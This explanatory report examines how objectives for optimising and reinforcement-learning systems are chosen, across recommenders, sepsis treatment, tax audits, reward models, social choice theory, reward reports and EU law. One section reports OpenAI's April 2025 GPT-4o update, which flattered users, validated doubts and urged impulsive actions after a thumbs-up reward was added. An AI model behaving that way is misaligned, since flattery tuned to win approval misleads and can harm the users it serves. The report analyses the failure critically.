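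**Hidden reasons for treatment.** Jeter and colleagues also argued that the system's advice looked unsafe, citing a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example came from a different model and a single patient, and that some outside factor probably explained the doctors' behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but it also illustrates hidden confounding. If doctors acted on a factor that the records omit, an algorithm may attribute that factor's effects to the drugs.

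**Sparse rewards.** A single result after 90 days gives little information about which of 14 decisions helped. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to consider earlier signs, such as whether blood pressure stayed above the recommended level. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. They chose 90-day survival because it matters to patients. This is a strong argument for the goal, but the difficulty of learning from a single late result remains.

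The model of patients also predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This match is good evidence that the model reproduces what doctors did, but it can't show what would have happened under different treatment.

### When to start vasopressin

Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually treat it first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied reinforcement learning to the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by Europe's intensive care society, the team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian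 hospitals and tested it on the rest.

Lesnick, who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, gives the main results.

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to about 35% dying.

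Testing the model in many other hospitals makes it less likely that the result reflects the habits of the five California hospitals. But the comparison still depends on why some patients' treatment matched the model's advice. The percentages in the table imply that the model would give vasopressin to at least 81% of the patients whose doctors did not give it. If those doctors had good reasons that were not recorded, the estimate could be wrong.

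The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this model's timing, so they do not directly contradict it. Other observational research is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes an analysis that linked starting within six hours to fewer deaths. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* concludes from another 2025 study that outcomes depend more on the severity of shock than on any fixed time limit.

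In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick called the study interesting but not yet a reason to change his practice. The researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Randomly assigning some patients or hospitals to treatment guided by the model's advice would show whether the advice itself saves lives.

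### Counting the burden of messages

Designers can also include a side effect in the reward. Oralytics is an app that works with an electric toothbrush and sends messages encouraging people to brush well. Its algorithm, a contextual bandit, decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send one. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes a plan for about 70 people to use the app for ten weeks, or 140 decisions per person.

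Too many messages can make people ignore the app, but a bandit does not plan for later effects. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds of good brushing now, and annoyance then takes 3 seconds off each of the next five brushings. The net effect is a loss of 5 seconds, yet the bandit's reward for sending the message is 10. If the designers subtract 15 from that reward, it becomes -5, which matches the net effect, and the bandit does not send the message.

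*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) proposes a penalty of this kind. The bandit learns from brushing quality minus the penalty, but the researchers judge it on brushing quality alone. The penalty therefore helps the bandit improve brushing quality and does not count annoyance as a harm in itself. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), Trella, Zhang and colleagues report that they deployed Oralytics in a registered clinical trial and planned a second, randomised phase for spring 2025.

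### Choices that remain after agreeing on survival

Almost everyone would agree that sepsis treatment should save lives, so the goal is less contested than equal spending on rides to court or the target of a tax audit. But the AI Clinician's designers counted survival at 90 days, while the main outcome in the vasopressin study was death in hospital. These measures can favour different treatments. Suppose treatment A gets 80 of 100 patients home alive, of whom 70 are still alive after 90 days, while treatment B gets 78 of 100 home, of whom 73 are still alive after 90 days.

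Designers can also choose different proxies. According to ICU Management & Practice, the vasopressin model's training objective included stable circulation as well as survival. Stable circulation gives the system earlier feedback, but someone has to decide how much weight it gets. With too much weight on it, the system may learn to improve readings at the expense of survival, a risk that worried Komorowski and colleagues about short-term targets.

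Survival also doesn't measure the condition of the survivors, so a patient who needs dialysis for life counts the same as one who recovers fully. Adding a penalty for kidney failure would require deciding how many cases are as bad as one death, and patients, relatives and doctors could reasonably disagree.

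## Who sets the objective, and by what method

Even when everyone agrees on a broad goal such as survival, someone has to choose the measure, the weights and the limits. The table shows who chose them in the main cases. The fourth column lists people affected by the system who, according to the published accounts, had no formal part in choosing its objective.

| Case and status | Who chose the objective | What it counted | Affected people without a formal say | Who could change it |
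|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Kuaishou and Tencent recommendations (live) | Company staff | Viewing, visits, reactions or a satisfaction metric | Viewers and video makers | The company |
| Facebook's 2018 feed (live) | Staff and executives | Points for comments, reactions and reshares | Users, publishers, political parties | The company |
| Insurance prices (simulated or tested on records) | Insurers and researchers | Profit or revenue, sometimes with retention | Customers | The insurer, within regulators' limits |
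| HunchLab patrols (live) | Police departments and Azavea | Forecast crimes, weighted by severity and patrol efficacy | Residents | The police department |
| Rides to court (simulated) | Researchers | Attendance, minus a penalty for unequal spending | Clients | A public defender's office, if it adopted the system |
| Audits of tax credits (live) | The IRS, under political pressure | Mainly overclaimed credits | People who claim the credits | The IRS and Congress |
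| Greek border tests (live in 2020) | The government and researchers | Infections found | Travellers | The government |
| ARMMAN's calls (live from 2022) | ARMMAN and researchers | Weeks in which women listened | The women | ARMMAN |
| AI Clinician (tested on records) | Researchers | Survival after 90 days | Patients and relatives | The researchers |

Outsiders brought about a clear change in two of these cases. The FCA banned price walking, and the IRS cut its credit audits after researchers measured a racial gap. In both cases the outsiders had detailed records of what happened to individuals. Facebook's own staff also proposed changes, but Zuckerberg would not launch one of them if it reduced the metric it was meant to correct by too much.

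### A product team picks a proxy

A product team usually chooses something it can count, trains a system to raise it, and runs an A/B test. The test shows whether the new version raises the measure, often within a week and with a known margin of error. Because the team usually judges the test by that same measure or a closely related one, the test doesn't show whether the measure is a good one.

Goodhart's law covers four ways a measure can fail once someone tries to raise it. The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Suppose true quality and measurement error vary equally across a set of videos. A video that scores 10 points above average is then typically only 5 points better than average, and the other 5 points are luck. When a team selects more strictly for high scores, the number of points due to luck also tends to rise.

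In the *extremal* variant, the measure works over the usual range but fails when a system pushes it further. Under the first reward in the Málaga simulation, every patrol went to the square with the most recorded crime, though sending one patrol there may be sensible. In the *causal* variant, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Confirmations of court reminders may be related to attendance in this way, if reliable people are more likely to do both.

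In the *adversarial* variant, people learn what the system rewards and exploit it, as publishers did with Facebook's points. Gilbert and colleagues use the term mainly in this sense.

Each variant needs a different remedy. More data reduces noise, and a cap or diminishing returns can stop patrols from concentrating in one place. A randomised trial can show whether raising the measure also advances the goal. But an early trial can't show how people will exploit the measure after a year of use, so the team has to keep checking.

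### An agency translates a statute

A public agency starts with a law, which gives it a purpose and an authority that a product team lacks. Some legal requirements translate fairly directly into an objective. US guidelines called for agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments, and the tax bandit's designers turned this into a requirement for an unbiased estimate.

But laws rarely specify how much of one goal to give up for another. US tax law defines what each person owes, but it doesn't determine whether an examiner should spend the day on several small credit claims or one complicated business return. The IRS could defend either choice as enforcing the law, although the choice affects how often it audits Black taxpayers.

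Legislatures also divide work between agencies, and each agency may optimise its own part as if the rest were fixed. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then sets the toll. The toll changes how many people drive, which changes how many reserved lanes would be useful. Rides to court pose the same difficulty, because the public defender pays for transport while judges decide what happens to people who miss a hearing.

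### Stakeholders state their trade-offs

An organisation can also ask people how much of one thing they would give up for another, as the court-ride survey did for attendance and equality. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues designed their formula for the preferences of a single planner, and contrast it with methods that settle competing claims between individuals. The planner can use survey results, but the formula has no term for disagreement among respondents.

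Someone must also decide whom to ask. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start with everyone the system will affect. If that is too many people, an organisation could draw a representative sample, hold an election for representatives, or let people delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children would need someone to speak for them. In practice, language model developers have often recruited raters through online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

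According to Conitzer and colleagues, a good question is natural to answer, reveals what people value, and gives developers an answer they can use in training. Few people could sensibly answer "What should λ be?" An open discussion would reveal more about their values but would be hard to turn into a number. Asking people to choose between two concrete plans, with the attendance and spending of each shown, is a reasonable compromise.

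Surveys rely on people already having a preference to report. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where a system has yet to learn the right standard, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no agreed standard exists. More data can help with uncertainty, but indeterminacy requires people to work out a standard together, which is a reason to run workshops as well as surveys.

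Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to treat dissent as information. Suppose a client in a workshop about rides objects that judges should issue fewer warrants. That might be the most useful answer, but a survey about dividing rides would have no box for it. But the more perspectives a workshop includes, the harder it is to reach a decision that anyone can put into practice.

### A reward model learned from ratings

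Developers can avoid writing a formula by showing people pairs of results and asking which is better. A *reward model* then learns to give higher scores to the results that people prefer. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT this way. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method of learning a reward from raters' preferences treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the model learns a difference in reward of about 1.1. That difference is the same whether every rater finds the choice close and picks A three times in four, or three quarters of them always prefer A and the rest always prefer B.

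Later training can make the majority's advantage much larger. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Developers choose β to set how strongly the reward changes the model. If A and B start out equally likely, A's probability becomes 75% when β is 1 and 99.6% when β is 5, in which case the quarter of raters who preferred B would almost never see it.

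Learning from ratings still requires choosing a proxy, because someone has to tell the raters what to look for. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this method to train a recommender by reinforcement learning proper. The rater, who could be a person or a program, compares two histories of app use and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of satisfaction. They report better results than earlier methods on three new test tasks, but the tasks measure engagement, so the learned reward has the same weakness as a reward for visits or viewing time.

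### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also come directly from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic* (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

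OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes highly rated responses more likely. Like the training of InstructGPT, this is a one-step bandit. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and incorporated fresher data.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how this can happen.

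| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the company judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

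By Sunday 27 April the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small changes.

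OpenAI's two accounts differ on how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, presents this data as a normal part of teaching its models, while the longer account describes it as an additional signal introduced with the update. Both could be true if the company had previously used the data in another way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky because it might go wrong in many ways.

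The episode is good evidence that user approval can fail as a test of a model, because users in the trial approved of a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also changed several things at once, and neither account includes a test of the update with only that signal removed.

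In the earlier account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it would still have to measure that satisfaction. If it counted how often people came back, it would face the same problem as Kuaishou, since a person may return to a chatbot because it flatters her.

### A constraint replaces a weight

Designers can turn a value into a fixed limit instead of deciding how much it is worth. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. The city can hire a private company that maximises profit while meeting a minimum level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or run a public service that maximises access within a budget.

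| Network | Yearly result | Low-income residents served |
|---|---|---|
| Small | £5m profit | 10,000 |
| Medium | £3m profit | 20,000 |
| Large | £1m loss | 35,000 |

If the contract requires service to at least 15,000 low-income residents, the company chooses the medium network. A public agency with £1 million to spend chooses the large one. Both care about access and money, but the company must meet a minimum level of access, while the agency must stay within a budget.

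A constraint in effect gives a value unlimited weight until it reaches a set minimum, and no weight beyond that. The retention limit in insurance works this way.

Constraints suit protections that an organisation owes to every individual, such as the UK rule on renewal prices. They also suit some values that make poor objectives, such as safety. Laufer and colleagues point out that a carmaker concerned only with safety would build a car that did not move.

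Someone still has to choose the level of the limit. Glukhov (2022) warns in *Reward is not enough* that if the limits are too tight, the designers' rules will determine most of what a system does, while limits that are too loose may allow harmful behaviour. A rule also may not produce the intended result. In UK home insurance, for example, the price gap narrowed mainly because new customers paid more.

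### Several objectives kept apart

Designers can also keep the objectives separate. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems whose reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. The designers discard any policy that another policy outperforms on every objective, and a person chooses among the rest. BBVA's managers had a similar choice when they saw the best revenue available at each level of retention.

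Comparing policies that weight the goals differently shows decision-makers how much of one goal they would give up for another before they commit to a weight, but they still have to choose. The comparison also gets harder with more objectives. A manager can read a curve of revenue against retention, but few people could compare hundreds of policies on six measures.

Two agencies could use the same fairness formula and choose opposite policies if they weight the groups' results differently. One formula that Reuel and Ma describe sorts the groups' results from worst to best and gives each position a weight. Suppose one policy gives two groups 2 and 8 points, while another gives them 4 and 5. With equal weights, the first policy scores 5 and the second 4.5. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off group and 0.2 on the other, they score 3.2 and 4.2. The second policy scores higher whenever the worse-off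 group's weight exceeds 0.6.

### Why combining preferences is not a technical detail

After a survey, workshop or rating exercise, someone still has to combine different people's views. Suppose three people must choose a plan for rides to court. Plan A gets the most people to court, plan B spends equally on each group, and plan C costs the least.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
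|---|---|---|---|
| Public defender | A | B | C |
| Community representative | B | C | A |
| Budget officer | C | A | B |

In a group of three people choosing among plans A, B and C, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever plan the group adopts, two members would prefer the same alternative.

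If the group votes in rounds, the person who sets the order can decide the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, because A eliminates B and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for every plan. A reward model trained on these comparisons would give all three plans the same reward, so it would predict an even split on every pair, although each vote was two to one.

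The counting method can matter even without a tie. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters whose majorities form the same circle. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for first place, one for second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out | A, which beats B by 12 to 11 after C drops out |
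| Ranked pairs | The narrowest majority in the circle does not count | B, because A's 12–11 win over B does not count |

Nobody changed a vote, but each method has a different winner. *Social choice theory* is the study of such methods. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, concerns ways of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It shows that no method can meet all of these conditions:

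- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It gives a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- It ranks A above B whenever everyone does.
- It ranks A and B using only how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

In practice, most methods give up the fourth condition, so opinions about C can affect whether A or B comes out ahead.

### Social choice theory as a guide

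Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory when they train AI systems on people's feedback. They expect fairer results, fewer factual mistakes because more people can notice what others missed, and wider acceptance of the system. They also want developers to avoid repeating mistakes that voting theorists have already studied.

Developers can change the voting rule by mistake through a routine step in preparing the data, as Halpern and colleagues show. In an idealised setting with complete data, a standard reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, so it ranks answers that few people dislike above those that a narrower majority strongly supports. If developers first reduce the raters' judgements on each pair to a majority vote, as many do, the ranking instead depends on how many of these pairwise votes an answer wins.

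A Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose three people prefer answer X to answer Y and two prefer Y, so X wins by 3 points to 2. A developer then adds a paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. Y now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the learned reward can depend on how often each idea appears in the sample.

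There are also arguments against relying on the theory. Elections have a short list of candidates, while a reward model must generalise from a few comparisons to new answers, new questions and people nobody asked. Halpern and colleagues add that the trained system's behaviour is what ultimately matters, and a reward model with good voting properties may still produce a system without them. Arrow's theorem also means people can reasonably object to any method.

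A voting rule also can't decide who votes or what is on the ballot. A vote among all UK drivers might have kept price walking if people who switched insurers every year outnumbered loyal customers. No way of counting votes on plans A, B and C would lead to fewer warrants. The theory is most useful after someone with authority has chosen the voters and the options, because it can then show which disagreements a method will hide.

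### Reward choice as a political act

Gilbert and colleagues argue that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. They fear that, in areas such as road traffic, a company could decide alone what a whole system should aim for. They want designers of important systems to be more like civil engineers, with qualifications certified by public authorities. They also want policymakers to help settle disputed choices. Dobbe and colleagues say that every technology is political and that the people it affects should help decide what it is for.

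The tax and police cases support this view. No technical test could show how many burglaries are as bad as one robbery, or whether audits should target overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax. But political authority doesn't guarantee a good objective. Elected politicians pressed the IRS to pursue the credits, and the resulting audits fell disproportionately on Black taxpayers. If a government set the weights for social media, it could also favour posts it liked.

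A public authority can also constrain the objective without choosing all of it. The FCA left insurers free to maximise profit but banned one kind of price.

Dobbe and colleagues ask whether people can leave a system ("exit") and whether they can get it changed ("voice"). These questions help show where public control matters most. Someone who dislikes X's ranking can use the chronological feed or leave. Taxpayers and defendants can't choose another tax office or court, so they have a stronger claim to a say in the system's objective.

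### Explicit objectives and human discretion

A written objective can be easier to examine than the judgement of many officials. Henderson and colleagues make this argument about environmental inspections, and Purves and Jenkins point out that a police commander's biases may leave little trace. The tax case supports them, because the researchers could state different targets precisely, simulate each one and compare whom it selected. They could not have rerun thousands of examiners' hunches in the same way.

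But people can inspect an objective only if they can see the relevant parts, and X published its formula without the weights. Even complete weights can mislead. In the Atlanta simulation, halving the weight on the larger area's waiting times hardly changed its average wait. The IRS's objective didn't mention race, so inspecting it would not have revealed the racial gap in audits. Researchers found that gap by measuring who was audited.

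A formula also does not show why something was left out of it. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula would look the same whether the company had overlooked those conditions or ignored them on purpose. To tell the difference, an investigator would need records of how people made the decision.

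Making an objective explicit therefore helps mainly when outsiders can see its weights, its results and how it was chosen. Without that access, a formula may be harder to challenge than an official who has to explain a decision in person.

### Decisions that should not be optimised

Some critics would keep certain decisions out of this framework. Laufer and colleagues say that refusing to use an optimiser is sometimes right, especially when its goals are contested or in conflict. Dobbe and colleagues would keep open the option of not building a system if people still disagree about its design after discussion. A moral argument also supports excluding some decisions. If a person has a right not to be jailed without good reason, a gain for others can't justify jailing her.

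This argument is strongest for pretrial release. Exploration would mean deciding at random whether to jail someone, and a reward for court attendance would count jail as a success because jailed defendants always appear. A limit on the reward could rule out particular abuses, but it would not give defendants the individual reasons that a judge can be required to provide.

The case for refusing to optimise is much weaker for ARMMAN's calls and Greece's border tests. ARMMAN could call only a few hundred women a week with or without an algorithm, and calling them in order of enrolment did less to keep them listening than using the algorithm did. Refusing to optimise would not have produced more health workers. Dobbe and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer arrangement.

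Rides to court fall between these cases. A public defender with a fixed budget has to choose which clients get rides, and a written rule could help the office choose consistently. A county that can also change its warrant practice should first decide whether to do so.

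## Documentation and law that reach the objective

Outsiders can judge a system's objective only if they have a record of what the system maximises, who chose that and when it changed. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document for this, the *reward report*. They intend it for predictors that are retrained as well as for reinforcement learning systems, because both keep changing after launch.

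### What goes into a reward report

| Section | What the designers write down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and the dates when the reward applies |
| Optimisation intent | The purpose, the horizon, the measures in the reward and the known ways it can go wrong |
| Institutional interface | The people with a stake in the system, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | The reward formula, the reasons for its weights and the retraining schedule |
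| Evaluation | The tests before launch, and how well they predict live behaviour |
| System maintenance | The date of the next review, the events that would bring it forward and a log of changes |

Designers use the form's optimisation intent section to separate the measures they reward from *oversight metrics*, which they only monitor. MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, monitors logins and monthly active users but does not train its system to raise them. Kuaishou rewards its system for bringing users back sooner. Both organisations' dashboards could show the same figures, so a reader would need this section to tell their objectives apart.

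A *model card*, an older kind of document, describes what a trained model is for and how well it performs. A card might correctly state that a video app predicts watch time equally well for all age groups, and it would stay correct if the company doubled the weight on watch time. Gilbert and colleagues consider the log of changes the main difference between the two documents. They argue that even a series of model cards would leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds.

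The log matters because designers cannot foresee how people will respond to a system. They therefore have to revise the report on a schedule, and sooner if, for example, a safety metric crosses a threshold.

### Three worked examples

MovieLens has been live since 1997. It is a retrained predictor that estimates how a user would rate each film, then sorts the films by

score = 0.9 × rank of predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

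Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings in the past ten days. A film with ranks of 0.95 for rating and 0.10 for popularity scores 0.865. One with 0.90 for both scores 0.90 and appears first. Before version 4.0 only the predicted rating counted, so the first film would have led. The reward report records this change and the reason for it, which was evidence that combining the two ranks made users more satisfied. It also records a weakness in the data. The site stores the time of each rating, which may be long after the user watched the film, so the researchers can't easily tell how their recommendations affect viewing.

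The second example is partly invented. Project Flow is real software for training traffic control by reinforcement learning in simulation. Gilbert and colleagues imagine that California's transport department, Caltrans, uses it to guide self-driving cars near a freeway exit and so smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The reward is

25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − h, 0)

where v is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second and h is the gap in seconds between each guided car and the vehicle ahead. Raising the speed from 20 to 21 earns one point, which is also what the system loses if 20 cars follow half a second too closely. The formula has no term for what happens on nearby streets.

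| Date in the invented log | Entry |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Caltrans starts the system and agrees to review it with two cities every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Results fall short of the simulation, so the team models 800 metres of road instead of 500 |
| April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the system holds up diesel vehicles. Officials start monitoring diesel traffic but leave the reward alone |
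| May 2021 | The new figures show far fewer diesel vehicles using the exit |
| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials set up a taskforce |

With this log, officials could trace the complaints to the freeway system. They could not have found the cause in the reward, which covers only the freeway and is discounted by half for results a little over two minutes away. But in the story, officials also recorded a problem in April and did little about it until residents complained in June.

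Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and planned to retrain it on users' feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Gilbert and colleagues compiled a report on it from public documents, with help from Meta's team. They found that by January 2023 Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the model, and that its criteria for doing so were not completely clear. Users could downvote a message but had no other direct way to contest it. They reacted positively only about 4% of the time, so the ratings may have come mainly from exceptionally good or bad replies.

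The researchers keep a public collection of reward reports and invite contributions. Their own examples are a reconstruction from a published history, a partly fictional case and a report on another organisation's product. These show that a completed report can be useful, but not that a company would keep one up to date when an entry might embarrass it.

### Objections to disclosure

A company may object that its reward is a trade secret. It could give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter one, but the public version can easily leave out what matters most, as X's 2026 formula left out the weights.

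Another objection is that people will exploit a published objective. The risk depends on the system. Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula even though its points were internal, because they could see which posts did well. A taxpayer usually can't learn the audit rules by trial and error, so publishing an exact cut-off would help people stay just below it. A tax office could still publish its target, such as total unpaid tax, and the share of audits it chooses at random.

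Disclosure may also change nothing. In the Project Flow story, the cities can review and contest the system, but Caltrans operates it and has discretion over much of the response. A reward report would be more useful to residents if someone outside Caltrans could order a change.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

A law reaches an objective if it makes a company disclose, assess or change what its system maximises. A law that only requires the removal of illegal posts deals with outputs. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, deals with both objectives and outputs.

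Under Article 27, online platforms above a minimum size must state the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others, but they don't have to publish numerical weights. In the earlier example of posts P and Q, the order changes once a reply counts more than twice as much as a like, so a reader who knows only that replies matter more than likes can't work out which post comes first.

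Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Users can then avoid personalised ranking, but the platform can still maximise viewing time, for example by showing everyone the videos that people watch longest.

These platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from the design of their algorithms. Jacobs notes in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll* that the law leaves the definition of such risks open-ended. The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and has used the duty on systemic risks to challenge engagement-driven ranking.

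| Date | Company | Preliminary finding | Change the Commission wants in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok and Meta | Too little data access for researchers | None |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | "Adapting" the recommender |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Less focus on engagement |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Harmful "rabbit holes" | No use of viewing time as a signal, and more reliance on stated preferences |

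The European Commission's February 2026 announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app. Kuaishou counts more frequent app openings as a success. A company can therefore treat frequent openings as evidence of satisfaction while a regulator treats them as evidence of harm, and the frequency alone does not establish either.

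The July finding covered how Meta's optimisation of formats such as Reels and Stories could lead to excessive use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. "Less focused on engagement" is hard to enforce without a way to measure it, because Meta could cut the weight it gives engagement by 1% and claim to have complied.

The November finding is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more of whatever a user interacts with, even content about sadness or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that, in the Commission's preliminary view, the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's choice to see less of something.

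Some invented numbers show why that matters. Say a feed scores videos by

score = predicted minutes watched − w × 1 if the user has asked to see less of the topic

A user has pressed "not interested" on weight-loss videos but still tends to watch them for two minutes, and cookery videos for one. With w at 0.5, a weight-loss video scores 1.5 and a cookery video 1, so the weight-loss video still ranks first. The cookery video ranks first only if w is above 1. If TikTok removed viewing time from the formula, any positive w would be enough to put the cookery video first.

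"Disabling viewing time as a signal" could still mean that TikTok stops using past viewing to predict a user's interests, removes predicted viewing from the score, or stops choosing between versions of the algorithm by how much viewing they produce. If TikTok did only the first, the system could still use other clues, such as likes and location, to learn to maximise viewing. An effective order would have to cover all three.

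None of these findings is a final decision. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok told Reuters that the November findings distorted how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, had a reported revenue target of $186 billion for 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

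Enforcement is slow. The Commission opened the TikTok case in February 2024 after studying the company's risk assessment (BetaNews, *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors*, 2024). Its findings on the feed were still preliminary 33 months later. Jacobs reports that in an earlier case against X, more than a year passed between the first findings and the ruling.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants clear, binding rules for the industry instead of small fixes. With general rules, the Commission would not have to argue the same point against each company. But such rules would need a workable definition of "addictive design", and Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, points out that the term still lacks a precise one. She describes it as a combination of features, user data and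 algorithms that maximises engagement. On that view, banning only infinite scroll would leave much of the problem in place.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act addresses systems' objectives mainly through documentation requirements, and only for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex IV requires developers to document what the system "is designed to optimise for", its main design choices and the assumptions behind them. This documentation resembles part of a reward report, but it goes to authorities on request, not to the public. Developers must also limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release.

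The list of high-risk uses covers only some of the cases discussed so far.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Police assessment of a person's risk of offending | High-risk, and banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Police forecasts for squares on a map | Not clearly on the list, which concentrates on individuals and evidence |
| Help for judges in researching facts and law or applying the law | High-risk |
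| Pricing of life and health insurance | High-risk |
| Pricing of motor and home insurance | Not on the list |
| Ranking of social media posts in general | Not on the list |

Tax audits are also largely outside it, because the Act's preamble says that systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

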